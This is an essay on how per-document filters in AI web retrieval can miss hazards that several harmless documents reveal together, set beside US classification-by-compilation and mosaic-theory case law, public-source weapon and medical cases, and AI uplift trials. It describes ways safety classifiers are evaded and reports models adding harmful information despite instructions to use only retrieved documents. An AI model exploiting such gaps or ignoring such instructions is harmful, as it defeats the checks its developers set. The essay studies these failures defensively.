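# The aggregation problem in AI retrieval: harmless documents that combine into hazardous knowledge

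## What per-document filters do and what they can miss

The aggregation problem arises when a set of items is hazardous or sensitive even though no single item in it is. Secrecy law has long addressed this through classification by compilation, which lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified papers. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises through web search. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now search the web while answering, and developers can filter what the models retrieve to keep dangerous material out of the answers. A common type of filter judges each document separately, so it can approve every document in a set even when the documents together reveal information it was meant to block.

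### From request to answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes how a model searches the web. When a user sends a request, the model determines from it whether outside information is needed and, if so, writes a search query. Anthropic's software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which may search several more times before it writes an answer with citations. The middle part of this process is retrieval, which means fetching documents or tool results and placing them before a model as it answers. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces a response, including the request, any standing instructions, earlier conversation and the retrieved documents.

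An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write a simple version of this as r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q), where i is an instruction such as "use only these documents", D is the handful of documents that a search program ranks as most relevant, q is the user's question, and ⊕ joins them into one text. G is the language model and r is its response. The model receives all the documents at once and can connect them, however each one got there.

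A per-document filter may make hundreds of separate decisions during a single research run. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while comparative research can take ten or more. OpenAI's documentation describes models that open pages, search within them and refine their queries as they read, often consulting more sources than they cite. An earlier version of the documentation described "deep research", a mode for long investigations, as often using hundreds of sources.

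### Why developers guard retrieval at all

Developers also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. They can filter the training data beforehand, or they can attempt unlearning, which is further training to erase a topic. These methods are appealing because nobody can trick a model into revealing what it never learned. They are even more appealing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't check requests and answers when other people run the model on their own computers.

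Filtering training data works to a degree. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) scored every training document for harmfulness and dropped those above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. The harmless abilities they tested showed no significant drop. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger filtered models and then tried to teach them the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (word fragments).

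Unlearning has a worse record. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes it as brittle because further training often recovers the suppressed information, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. In the newest work, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during training. A small model trained this way needed over 20 times as much text to relearn a body of medical knowledge as one trained with filtering alone.

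Filtering a model's training data doesn't help much if the model can look the material up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked models each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. A further treatment, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the topic, made models worse at answering with the passage, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passages.

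Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues had made the argument in principle a year earlier in *UnUnlearning* (2024). If a developer perfectly erases the concept of a tiger from a model, the model still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. A user can then reintroduce the tiger by describing a big striped cat. Erasing "striped" as well would damage the model's concept of a zebra. The researchers concluded that developers would need to filter content at the time of use even if unlearning were flawless.

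O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a model adds little when a search tool can find the hazardous material, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This objection is fair when a single page contains the answer. It is weaker when the answer is scattered over several pages, because the search engine returns only the pieces and somebody still has to work out what they mean together.

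### One document at a time

A per-document filter uses a classifier to give each retrieved document a hazard score, say between 0 and 1. It admits the document to the context if the score is below a threshold that the developer fixed in advance, and blocks it otherwise. The filter scores each document separately, so a set of documents gets through whenever every document in it scores below the threshold.

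NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a toolkit of such controls, calls filters on retrieved passages "retrieval rails" and lists them separately from checks on the user's input, the conversation, the tool calls and the finished output. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a retrieval rail can reject a passage, which keeps it out of the model's prompt, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. Anthropic and OpenAI also let developers allow or block web domains, which is the same procedure except that it filters documents by address instead of by score.

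*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated research system with guards at four stages. The guard at the research stage also checks references one at a time, using each one's web address, title and content. It gives a malicious reference the lowest possible rating and a warning tag before the list goes to the component that writes the report.

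### The plant closure

In an invented example, Harrow Castings plans to close its plant in Eastmere at the end of June but has not announced it. A search assistant has a filter, with a threshold of 0.80, meant to keep unannounced closures out of its answers. The board's memo on the closure would score 0.97, so the filter would block it.

A supplier asks the assistant how steady Harrow's orders are likely to be. The assistant finds three documents, and the per-document filter passes each one: a property agent's listing for an industrial building on Mill Road, Eastmere, vacant from 1 July; a Harrow careers page saying the Eastmere site is not recruiting until further notice; and a haulier's notice that daily collections from Mill Road stop on 30 June.

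| Item | Hazard score | Chance of closure given this item alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lease listing | 0.06 | 11% |
| Hiring freeze | 0.11 | 5% |
| Freight notice | 0.08 | 13% |

The right-hand column is based on made-up but ordinary assumptions. Suppose one plant in a hundred like this one closes in a given half-year, so the odds of closure start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that a lease listing of this sort is 12 times as likely to appear if the plant is closing as if it is not, the hiring freeze 5 times as likely, and the freight notice 15 times. Each item on its own leaves closure improbable, but multiplying the starting odds by all three gives 900 to 99, or about a 90% chance of closure. The dates also fit, so the supplier learns roughly when it would happen.

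(Multiplying like this assumes that the notices are independent of one another once we fix whether the plant is closing. If a slump in orders could produce both the hiring freeze and the lost freight run at a plant that stays open, the true figure is lower.)

The most telling pair, the listing and the freight notice, reaches only 65%. If the threshold for revealing the secret is 90%, its compositional depth (the smallest number of items that together support the conclusion) is three. A lower threshold, such as 65%, would make it two.

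Changing the threshold does not fix the filter. A threshold of 0.10 blocks the hiring notice, along with every other hiring notice that scores as high, but leaves the pair that yields 65%. A threshold of 0.05 blocks all three documents and presumably a large share of commercial property listings. Adding the scores does not work either, because these three sum to 0.25, while twenty irrelevant pages at 0.05 each sum to 1. The classifier scored each document sensibly, but without the other two as input, and the lease listing's score does not record that the listing concerns the same address as a freight notice. Whether any rule for single items could do better depends on formal conditions that have their own theory.

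### Failures that resemble aggregation

A hazardous answer can get past a per-document filter for reasons unrelated to combining documents, and such cases are not evidence of the aggregation problem.

The filter may simply misjudge a hazardous document. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, on 1,498 web pages related to harmful requests, without showing it the requests. It flagged 25.5% of them. Its recall, the share of hazardous cases that it flags, was 39.4% on the 315 pages that directly enabled the harmful act. The remedy for this poor recall is a better classifier. In the Eastmere example, the equivalent failure would be the board's memo being on the web and scoring 0.40.

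Someone may also have disguised the document so that hazardous content reads as harmless, or planted instructions in it for the model to follow. Many of the defences in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) address this general kind of tampering; one looks for embedded instructions, and another checks numerical claims across sources and over time. Here too the harm is in a single item, which someone has tampered with, whereas Harrow's property agent and haulier disguised nothing.

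An unsafe answer is easiest to mistake for aggregation when its hazardous content comes from the model's training rather than the documents. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. In 94.7% of cases, none of the retrieved paragraphs contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with safe ones. When An and colleagues read a sample of the answers, they found models turning a document's content to a harmful use, or adding information from their training despite instructions to use only the documents. Even one document could change a model's behaviour. Nawal and colleagues found much the same with pages that argued against the harmful act. The harmful details in the answer were often not on the page.

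An experiment can separate some of these by controlling what the documents contain. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a set including one that held the answer, documents on the topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 15.9% of the questions correctly with no documents and 82.9% when the set included the answer. It answered 17.3% correctly with documents on the topic that lacked the answer, and 2.3% with random ones. To detect aggregation, one would also want a condition in which the answer is spread across several documents, and another in which one piece is removed from that set.

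### What a wider screen would have in view

The smallest unit of screening is the single document, and a filter working at that level cannot detect what several documents reveal in combination. One possible remedy is to screen more material at once. Context-level screening judges the request, the retrieved items and the draft answer together. In the Eastmere case, it would have all three notices and, more usefully, a draft stating that the plant will probably close.

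Suppose instead that the supplier asks about property in Eastmere, then about jobs, then about freight, all in one session, meaning a continuous run of requests, retrievals and responses by one user or agent. Session and context largely overlap, since Claude's earlier search results return to the context in later turns of a conversation. They can differ when software trims old material, or when the model writes code to discard irrelevant results before they reach the context, a newer option that Anthropic describes. Session-level screening evaluates the accumulated history. It can also extend to several sessions linked to one account, which would be necessary if the supplier asked the questions on three different days. If a colleague asked the third question from another account, neither account's history would contain all the pieces.

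A screen may miss a hazard even when it can see all the pieces. Nawal and colleagues also gave Llama Guard the request and the page together. It stopped 86.1% of 577 pairs when the request was openly harmful, but only 35.0% when the same pages came with a bland request for a summary. The harmful requests alone had triggered it 97.1% of the time, so it was mostly reacting to the request. Each pair had only one page, so this did not test aggregation, but the supplier's question about Harrow is also very bland.

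A system that keeps a history can also miss harmful combinations. Huang and colleagues' system keeps one, and becomes stricter after two high-severity events within a fixed window or when severity ratings rise from stage to stage. Three notices that nobody rated as severe would trigger neither rule, leaving the guard on the finished report to detect the closure. A method in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* is better suited to this problem. It tags pieces of evidence and aggregates them over a sequence of queries to limit what the survey calls mosaic disclosure.

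The Eastmere example shows that aggregation is possible, which was never much in doubt. It doesn't show whether people or models actually do the assembly, which means combining scattered items into a conclusion that none of them states, when the items sit among hundreds of irrelevant pages and nobody has marked them as belonging together. Models might even do this unasked. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) concerns cases in which a model can infer something sensitive from several tool results although the user never requested it. If assembly does happen, can a screen that looks beyond single documents detect it when every item, and perhaps the request too, looks ordinary? How much harmless research would that screen block, and how many user histories would someone have to keep and read?

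## Classification rules and court decisions on compiled information

Filters that check documents one at a time can miss hazardous combinations. Officials who handle state secrets have much the same problem, and American law has two responses. Under classification by compilation, a collection is classified even though its individual items are not. The mosaic theory goes further and allows an agency to withhold a single harmless item because of what it might reveal when combined with others.

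### The rule and its two tests

The federal rule on compilations is section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

The first test applies the order's general standards for classification. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods. An official with classifying authority must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, so a general sense that a compilation is sensitive is not supposed to be enough. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, officials must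 leave the information unclassified, although nobody can enforce this rule in court.

The second test separates compilations from ordinary classification mistakes. If one page in the binder reveals the secret, officials should have classified that page, and the other pages are irrelevant. The test also matters for collections that are merely convenient. A list of a hundred public telephone numbers reveals nothing new unless it shows that an unacknowledged office employs forty people.

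Suppose the Eastmere plant were a naval repair yard, and the lease listing, hiring notice and freight notice were all unpublished Navy papers. The second test seems to be met, because the three papers make closure likely only when combined. The order sets no numerical threshold for how strongly a compilation must point to a conclusion to "reveal" it, and officials could reasonably disagree about the pair of papers that makes closure only 65% likely. The first test would depend on whether anyone could describe how early news of the closure would damage national security.

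Even if the Navy classified the set, each paper would stay unclassified. A clerk who checked only the markings could send out one paper a day, and by the third day the recipient would have the whole classified set. Classification by compilation offers much less protection when the reader combines the items than when somebody has already put them together in one document.

Presidents have regularly set classification policy by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order covered information whose release would do damage "either by itself or in the context of other information", a standard close to the mosaic theory. The current wording on compilations was already in George W. Bush's 2003 order.

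Executive Order 13526 was still in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises classification across the government. That August, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), its director named the order as the source of the rules. In early December, ISOO still listed a 2017 notice clarifying classification by compilation among its guidance, although it had cancelled two other notices from the same year.

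### How agencies apply it

Most people who apply the rule have no authority to decide that new information is classified. The implementing regulation, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), treats classification by compilation as a derivative action, meaning it applies a decision an authorised official has already made. If a combination reveals something that no existing decision covers, the person holding it must refer it to an official with original classification authority. In everyday practice, people therefore depend on security classification guides, in which agencies record what is classified and why.

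These guides are often poor. Inspectors reviewed nine of them and found all but one deficient in some respect, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user. The inspectors were looking at guides in general, but compilations are harder to cover than most subjects because the guide's writer has to foresee which harmless facts somebody will combine, and a thousand documents can form 499,500 different pairs.

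In July 2008, the Federation of American Scientists reported, the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions telling classifiers to consider compilation when they updated their guides. The stated reason was the large volume of data the Navy stored and transmitted on its networks and websites. Volume is a good reason to look for revealing combinations, though it does not help anyone find them. The Federation called the whole policy disputed and open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

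Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Combination, interrelation or compilation* (2008), NASA treated compilations as unclassified unless the process of compiling had added "some additional significant factor". The replacement rule, *Compilation* (2013), drops that presumption, repeats the two tests from the executive order, and defines compilations as aggregates of pre-existing unclassified items.

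A publication from the Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gives an example of how details can combine into classified information. A satellite image of a field may need no protection by itself, but adding its date, time and location and the satellite's orbit can make the product highly classified, presumably because the combination reveals something about the satellite as well as the field. The publication also warns that badly implemented retrieval tools can complicate such judgements because they break unclassified material into fragments for a model to use.

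### The mosaic theory in court

The mosaic theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact. Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that people usually offer it as an argument instead, and American judges have heard that argument since at least the 1970s.

*United States v. Marchetti* (1972) concerned a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement and was planning a book about the agency. A federal appeals court upheld an order that he submit his writing for review, and allowed the CIA to remove classified material that it had not already made public. The judges reasoned that a fact that seems trivial to an uninformed reader may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the subject. They thought courts were badly placed to acquire that view, so they declined to second-guess the CIA's classification decisions. The book was published in 1974 with 168 blanks marking the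 agency's deletions.

The mosaic metaphor comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their international messages. The government refused to confirm or deny whose messages the National Security Agency had acquired, and the appeals court accepted this under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Foreign governments already knew whom they had been communicating with and by what route, so a yes or no about one plaintiff could tell them which channels the agency was monitoring. The court compared intelligence work "in this age of computer technology" to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces, and gave the government's classified explanation the "utmost deference".

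Most later cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified information, and exemption 3 lets them withhold records that another statute protects. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the CIA withheld the names of lawyers it had hired and the fees it had paid them. The appeals court accepted that either detail could help an adversary trace a covert operation, and compared such details to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

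The Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The request concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme that had paid for research on controlling human behaviour at some 80 institutions. The CIA withheld the names of all the researchers and of 21 institutions. Congress had made the agency's director responsible for protecting intelligence sources, and the Court read "sources" broadly enough to include the researchers. It allowed the CIA to withhold the institutions' names too, because an observer who knew something about the programme could often identify the researcher from the institution. The justices thought the director's judgement deserved great deference, since the director was familiar with "the whole picture" and judges were not.

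The institutions in *Sims* are a clear case of assembly because the Court could say what a reader would combine and what would follow. Other decisions require less. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* summarises the cases as holding that harm to national security is always speculative to some extent, and that a judge who demanded proof of actual harm would be overstepping. In *ACLU v. DOJ* (2003), a trial court said that the agency's assessment of the danger only had to be reasonable, specific, plausible and made in good faith, whether or not the court agreed with it. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that the CIA need not show that disclosure would cause harm in every plausible circumstance.

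Old information can qualify too. According to the Department of Justice, a court in 1993 let the government withhold cryptographic material from 1934 because it might help someone interpret more sensitive documents encoded in a similar way.

*Center for National Security Studies v. DOJ* (2003) applied the theory to a complete list of names. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government refused to name the people it had detained during the investigation. Some of the names were already public, and detainees were free to identify themselves. Two of the three appeals judges nevertheless accepted that a full list would give terrorist groups a composite picture of the investigation, including where it had and had not succeeded. They relied on an exemption for law enforcement records and gave the government the same deference that courts give it in classification cases. The third judge,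 David Tatel, objected that the majority had accepted vague explanations for withholding very broad categories of information.

The closest parallel to web retrieval may be a 2017 case that the Electronic Privacy Information Center brought. The papers the government withheld included printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The Department of Justice reports that the trial court found it reasonable that releasing them could reveal security information not evident from the documents in isolation. Any Westlaw subscriber could presumably have read the same pages, but an outsider would not have known that government lawyers had chosen them.

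Judges sometimes reject the government's classification claims. In *Rosenberg v. DOD* (2018), a reporter sought records about military detainees. The court reviewed the records by type and found that releasing some would cause harm and releasing others would not. For instance, it decided that the government had not properly classified detainees' individual reactions to the news that they were being moved.

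### Pozen's critique and the government's reply

David Pozen, then a law student, wrote the first detailed study of the mosaic theory, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He defined the theory as a basic precept of intelligence gathering, that items of little or no use separately can gain significance in combination. He considered it essentially valid but objected to how agencies and courts had applied it. Tracing its history, he found that agencies had begun to use it more aggressively after September 11. Just Security also describes its use against FOIA requests as increasingly frequent from then on.

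One objection is that mosaic claims cannot be disproved. An agency argues that an adversary might combine the document with other information that nobody in the courtroom can list. A requester cannot refute this by showing that the document is harmless by itself, because the agency has already conceded that. Even proof that similar releases did no harm would not refute the claim, because an adversary may still be collecting information.

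The argument is also too broad. Almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, so the theory sets no obvious point at which an agency must stop withholding information. Charles Davis, a public records scholar who published an article on the subject in 2011, later argued to Defense Media Network that the theory's ambiguity lets the government justify secrecy for whatever it considers dangerous.

An argument this flexible is easy to abuse, and Pozen made much the same point in a radio interview with WNYC Studios. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But an official with a bad motive can make the same mosaic claim as one with a good motive, and the judge may be unable to tell them apart.

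When judges defer to agencies on mosaic claims, they give up a check that might have caught the weak ones. FOIA requires the agency to justify withholding information and directs judges to consider the question afresh, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any plausible prediction about an unknown adversary. Pozen therefore argued, against precedent, that judges should examine mosaic claims more closely.

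The government replies that an outsider cannot tell which piece completes the picture. Neither the requester nor the judge knows the secret, so a document's harmless appearance to them is no evidence that it is safe. WNYC Studios notes, in explaining the theory, that American analysts learn about foreign powers by assembling public scraps. Foreign analysts can presumably do the same, and an agency that had to identify the missing pieces in open court would be helping them. An agency can also correct a mistaken refusal later, but not a mistaken release.

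I find the reply convincing about judges who look at one document by itself, but it proves less than the government needs.

An agency knows its own secret but not what an adversary has already collected. In the Eastmere example, the freight notice raises a reader's estimate of the chance of closure from 1% to 13% if the reader has nothing else, and from 38% to 90% if the reader already has the lease listing and the hiring notice. An official deciding whether to release the notice would need to know which reader was asking, but under FOIA even that hardly matters, because a document released to one requester can reach everybody. A cautious official will assume the best-informed reader and withhold the notice, and the same assumption would justify withholding nearly anything else about the plant.

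The reply also does not rule out closer scrutiny. Judges can read a classified explanation in private, as they did in *Halkin*, and could ask the agency to describe there what the combined information would reveal and what this document contributes. The government could have done so in *Sims*, at least for the institutions. Neither side has much evidence about how often mosaic claims are justified, since the documents needed to check them are mostly still secret.

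### From state secrets to retrieval filters

The two tests in section 1.7(e) carry over quite well to retrieval and give a usable definition of the hazard. A set of retrieved pages is hazardous if the filter would have blocked a page that stated their combined conclusion outright, and none of the pages states it. The original Eastmere example meets both tests, because the filter would have blocked the board's memo and none of the three public notices mentions a closure. The legal remedy of withholding a piece carries over less well.

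The executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the government rarely tries to suppress work assembled from public sources, as it did in the *Progressive* case of 1979. A web filter, by contrast, deals almost entirely with facts that other people have published. If the filter blocks the haulier's notice, the supplier can still find it with an ordinary search engine. Blocking helps only to the extent that the supplier would not have found the notice, or understood its importance, without the assistant.

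A filter's operator, on the other hand, can know far more about the reader. A search assistant serves one reader at a time, and session-level screening can check whether this supplier has already seen the lease listing and the hiring notice. The operator could then let the freight notice through at 13% and stop it at 90%, which a FOIA officer cannot do. Some of the government's uncertainty remains because the operator still cannot see what the supplier learned elsewhere, but the operator does not have to treat every reader as the best-informed one.

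The operator may also see the conclusion, because context-level screening includes the model's draft answer. The screen can then remove the sentence about the closure and leave the three ordinary notices alone. A CIA official deciding which documents to release can't read a foreign analyst's draft first. The operator loses this advantage if the supplier asks only for the notices and combines them without the model.

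Pozen's complaint about unfalsifiable claims applies less to AI retrieval, because developers can test a filter. An agency cannot release the pieces of a real secret to find out whether anyone would assemble them, but developers can invent a secret and scatter its pieces among harmless pages. They can then count how often a model infers the secret with and without one of the pieces, as experiments on redaction do. They can also measure the filter's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags.

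Unchecked power may be a greater worry with search filters, however. A FOIA requester normally learns that the agency has refused and can sue, even if the judge is likely to defer. Someone using a search assistant may never learn that a filter removed a page, and the company that set the threshold may be the only party able to review it. The user can try another search engine, so a wrong decision often does less harm than a wrong FOIA refusal, but a filter can repeat the mistake for many users.

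### What classification bodies have written about AI

Official guidance on AI has so far concentrated on what employees enter into it. In a March 2026 notice, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified information, or controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which agencies must still protect, into systems that connect to the internet or fall outside approved environments. The notice gives no guidance on compilations, but it names Executive Order 13526, which includes section 1.7(e), as governing.

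This leaves a gap similar to the one in a per-document filter. Staff may not enter a compilation that an official has already classified. But an employee could give a chatbot fifty unclassified papers that no one has considered together, and every paper would comply with the rule. The notice also describes a type of system that takes in public web data while keeping the user's own information inside, so one context could contain both agency files and public pages.

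The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) treats AI mainly as a way to release records faster. The board, which advises the president and Congress on declassification, heard from researchers who were testing models on real data for possible use in processing FOIA requests and reviewing manuscripts before publication. Reviewers in both jobs must handle compiled information, but the report does not discuss it.

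The most direct treatment is a master's thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which Seldon summarised in April 2026 in *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*. Simmons argues that AI can combine seemingly unrelated data from many FOIA releases into something sensitive. Requesters do not have to disclose their intent, so someone could make a series of strategic requests over time and reconstruct how a law enforcement agency operates. Simmons recommends that agencies use AI tools to assess this risk before each release. To catch such combinations, a tool would have to compare the new records with earlier releases and with other public information. Seldon's summary gives no case in which a requester has reconstructed an agency's operations this way.

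## Cases and trials in which people worked from public sources

Judges who accepted mosaic arguments mostly assumed that a capable reader could fit the pieces together. Three attempts to do so are well documented, two involving nuclear weapons and one involving medicine. More recently, researchers have run controlled trials comparing people who have only the internet with people who can also consult an AI model.

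### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. American analysts were trying to predict which countries might get the bomb next, and they called the unknown newcomer the "Nth country". Livermore presumably wanted to know how far such a country could get with published material.

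The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the declassified records. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid all contact with classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because Livermore's managers feared that a committee member's expression could reveal which ideas were right. The physicists still needed security clearances, since American law treats a weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it.

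The work took three years instead of the planned one. Nobody built the device, so Livermore's specialists judged the design on paper. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, edited the project's report. Dobson later recalled that Frank told the pair after their final briefing at the laboratory that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

This is good evidence that public sources were enough for these particular people. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of post-war publications to read.

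It is harder to say how much of their success came from combining documents. They did a great deal of original calculation and already knew something about the subject. Their report also discusses "possible security leaks" they came across at the laboratory and in the literature. A published article containing a leaked fact would be hazardous on its own, so using it would not be a case of aggregation.

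Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the Department of Energy has withheld the details, including the bibliography. The department is therefore keeping secret a list of publications that were never secret. This makes sense if the hard part was knowing what to read, since anyone with the list would already know. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from estimating the compositional depth of the design, or even counting the sources.

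### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how the hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy for an accuracy check. Officials replied that it contained secrets, and the government sued to stop publication.

Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reproduces the trial judge's opinion. The government argued that it could restrict even public information that became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material.

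Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March, relying partly on the aggregation argument and partly on his finding that some of the article's central concepts were not public at all. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, had also testified that they were not. Warren found that some of the restricted material had already appeared in scattered public sources, but that Morland's account was more comprehensive and accurate than anything in print.

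Warren thought that using even the public material had taken skill, because a writer had to tell relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and make some correct guesses. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from one photograph in *Life* magazine. Nearly everyone else saw just a picture, so a filter that scored the photograph for hazard would have had to account for what Taylor already knew.

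Warren worried that the article could save a medium-sized country time in developing a hydrogen bomb by steering it away from approaches that fail. He did not believe that the article would let anyone build one, because that requires a large industry and many specialists. On this view, assembling public information can do harm by speeding up work that the reader might have finished anyway.

*United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, recounts how the case collapsed. Physicists at another government laboratory, Argonne, wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also published. The government gave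 up, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine ran the article in November.

The Argonne letter and Livermore's bibliography were both guides to publications that anyone could read, and officials classified both. Morland's article is weaker evidence than the Livermore design that someone can work out a weapon design from public sources, because Morland was not isolated from people who knew the answer, and the judge and the magazine disagreed about whether the essential pieces were public. The government's efforts to suppress the article were some evidence that it was accurate.

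The Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle out of court. It warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease by combining findings from published articles. The disease makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes how Swanson went through the titles of two sets of articles by hand. Researchers studying the disease had reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets (the cells that form clots) that clumped easily. Researchers studying fish oil had reported that one of its ingredients reduced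 both problems. The two groups did not cite each other, and nobody had put their findings together before.

Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes the general pattern, in which one body of work connects A with B, another connects B with C, and no article connects A with C. Here A is fish oil, B is thick blood and C is Raynaud's disease. One article from each body of work is enough to suggest the connection between A and C, so the compositional depth is two.

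Doctors tested the same idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly gave 32 patients either fish oil or an olive oil placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which. Swanson's reading had produced a good hypothesis, but it took this trial to find out which patients it held for. Fish oil helped people whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not those who had it as a result of another disease.

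Swanson later used the same method to connect magnesium with migraine, and he also applied it to published work on viruses as weapons. The method is the same whether the result is a treatment or a hazard, so a filter that tried to stop people from combining published findings in general would also prevent discoveries like the one about fish oil.

Finding the right pair of articles is harder than the finished argument suggests. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, researchers used a computer to rank everything indirectly connected with Raynaud's disease in the literature. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th on another measure. For migraine, magnesium came 166th and 458th on the same two measures. Swanson had not searched in this open-ended way, so the rankings are not a fair test of his method, but they give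 some idea of how many other candidates there are when nobody yet knows which connection is true.

### Attempts that left no record

We know about these three successes because Livermore commissioned one, a magazine fought another in court, and Swanson published the third. People who read for months without success rarely report it. The success rate could therefore be one in five or one in fifty thousand, and we can't determine which is closer from case reports alone.

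The Livermore experiment is a partial exception. The laboratory set the task before anyone knew how it would turn out, and it would presumably have recorded a failure. But it ran the experiment only once, with carefully chosen people.

Attempts that people concealed are missing too, including successful ones. A few become known because a company can see how customers use its product. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that might have supported weapons work, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Anthropic could not have seen this research if the scientists had used a library or a model running on their own computers.

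### Trials with a comparison group

In a controlled trial, researchers set everyone the same task, give only some participants access to a model, and count failures as well as successes. They usually call the difference in performance between the groups "uplift". Two studies from early 2024, one by RAND, an American research institute, and the other by OpenAI, became standard references. The table lists them with several small trials that followed. Most of the figures come from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

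| Trial | Participants | Task | Result for people with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack on paper | No significant difference in experts' ratings (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Answer written questions | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Tasks on several kinds of weapon | No significant difference |
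| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of a difference |
| Laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 people, 5 in each group | Laboratory work | Better results, but too few people to tell |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups of novices | Plan the acquisition of a biological weapon | 2.53 times the comparison group's score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |

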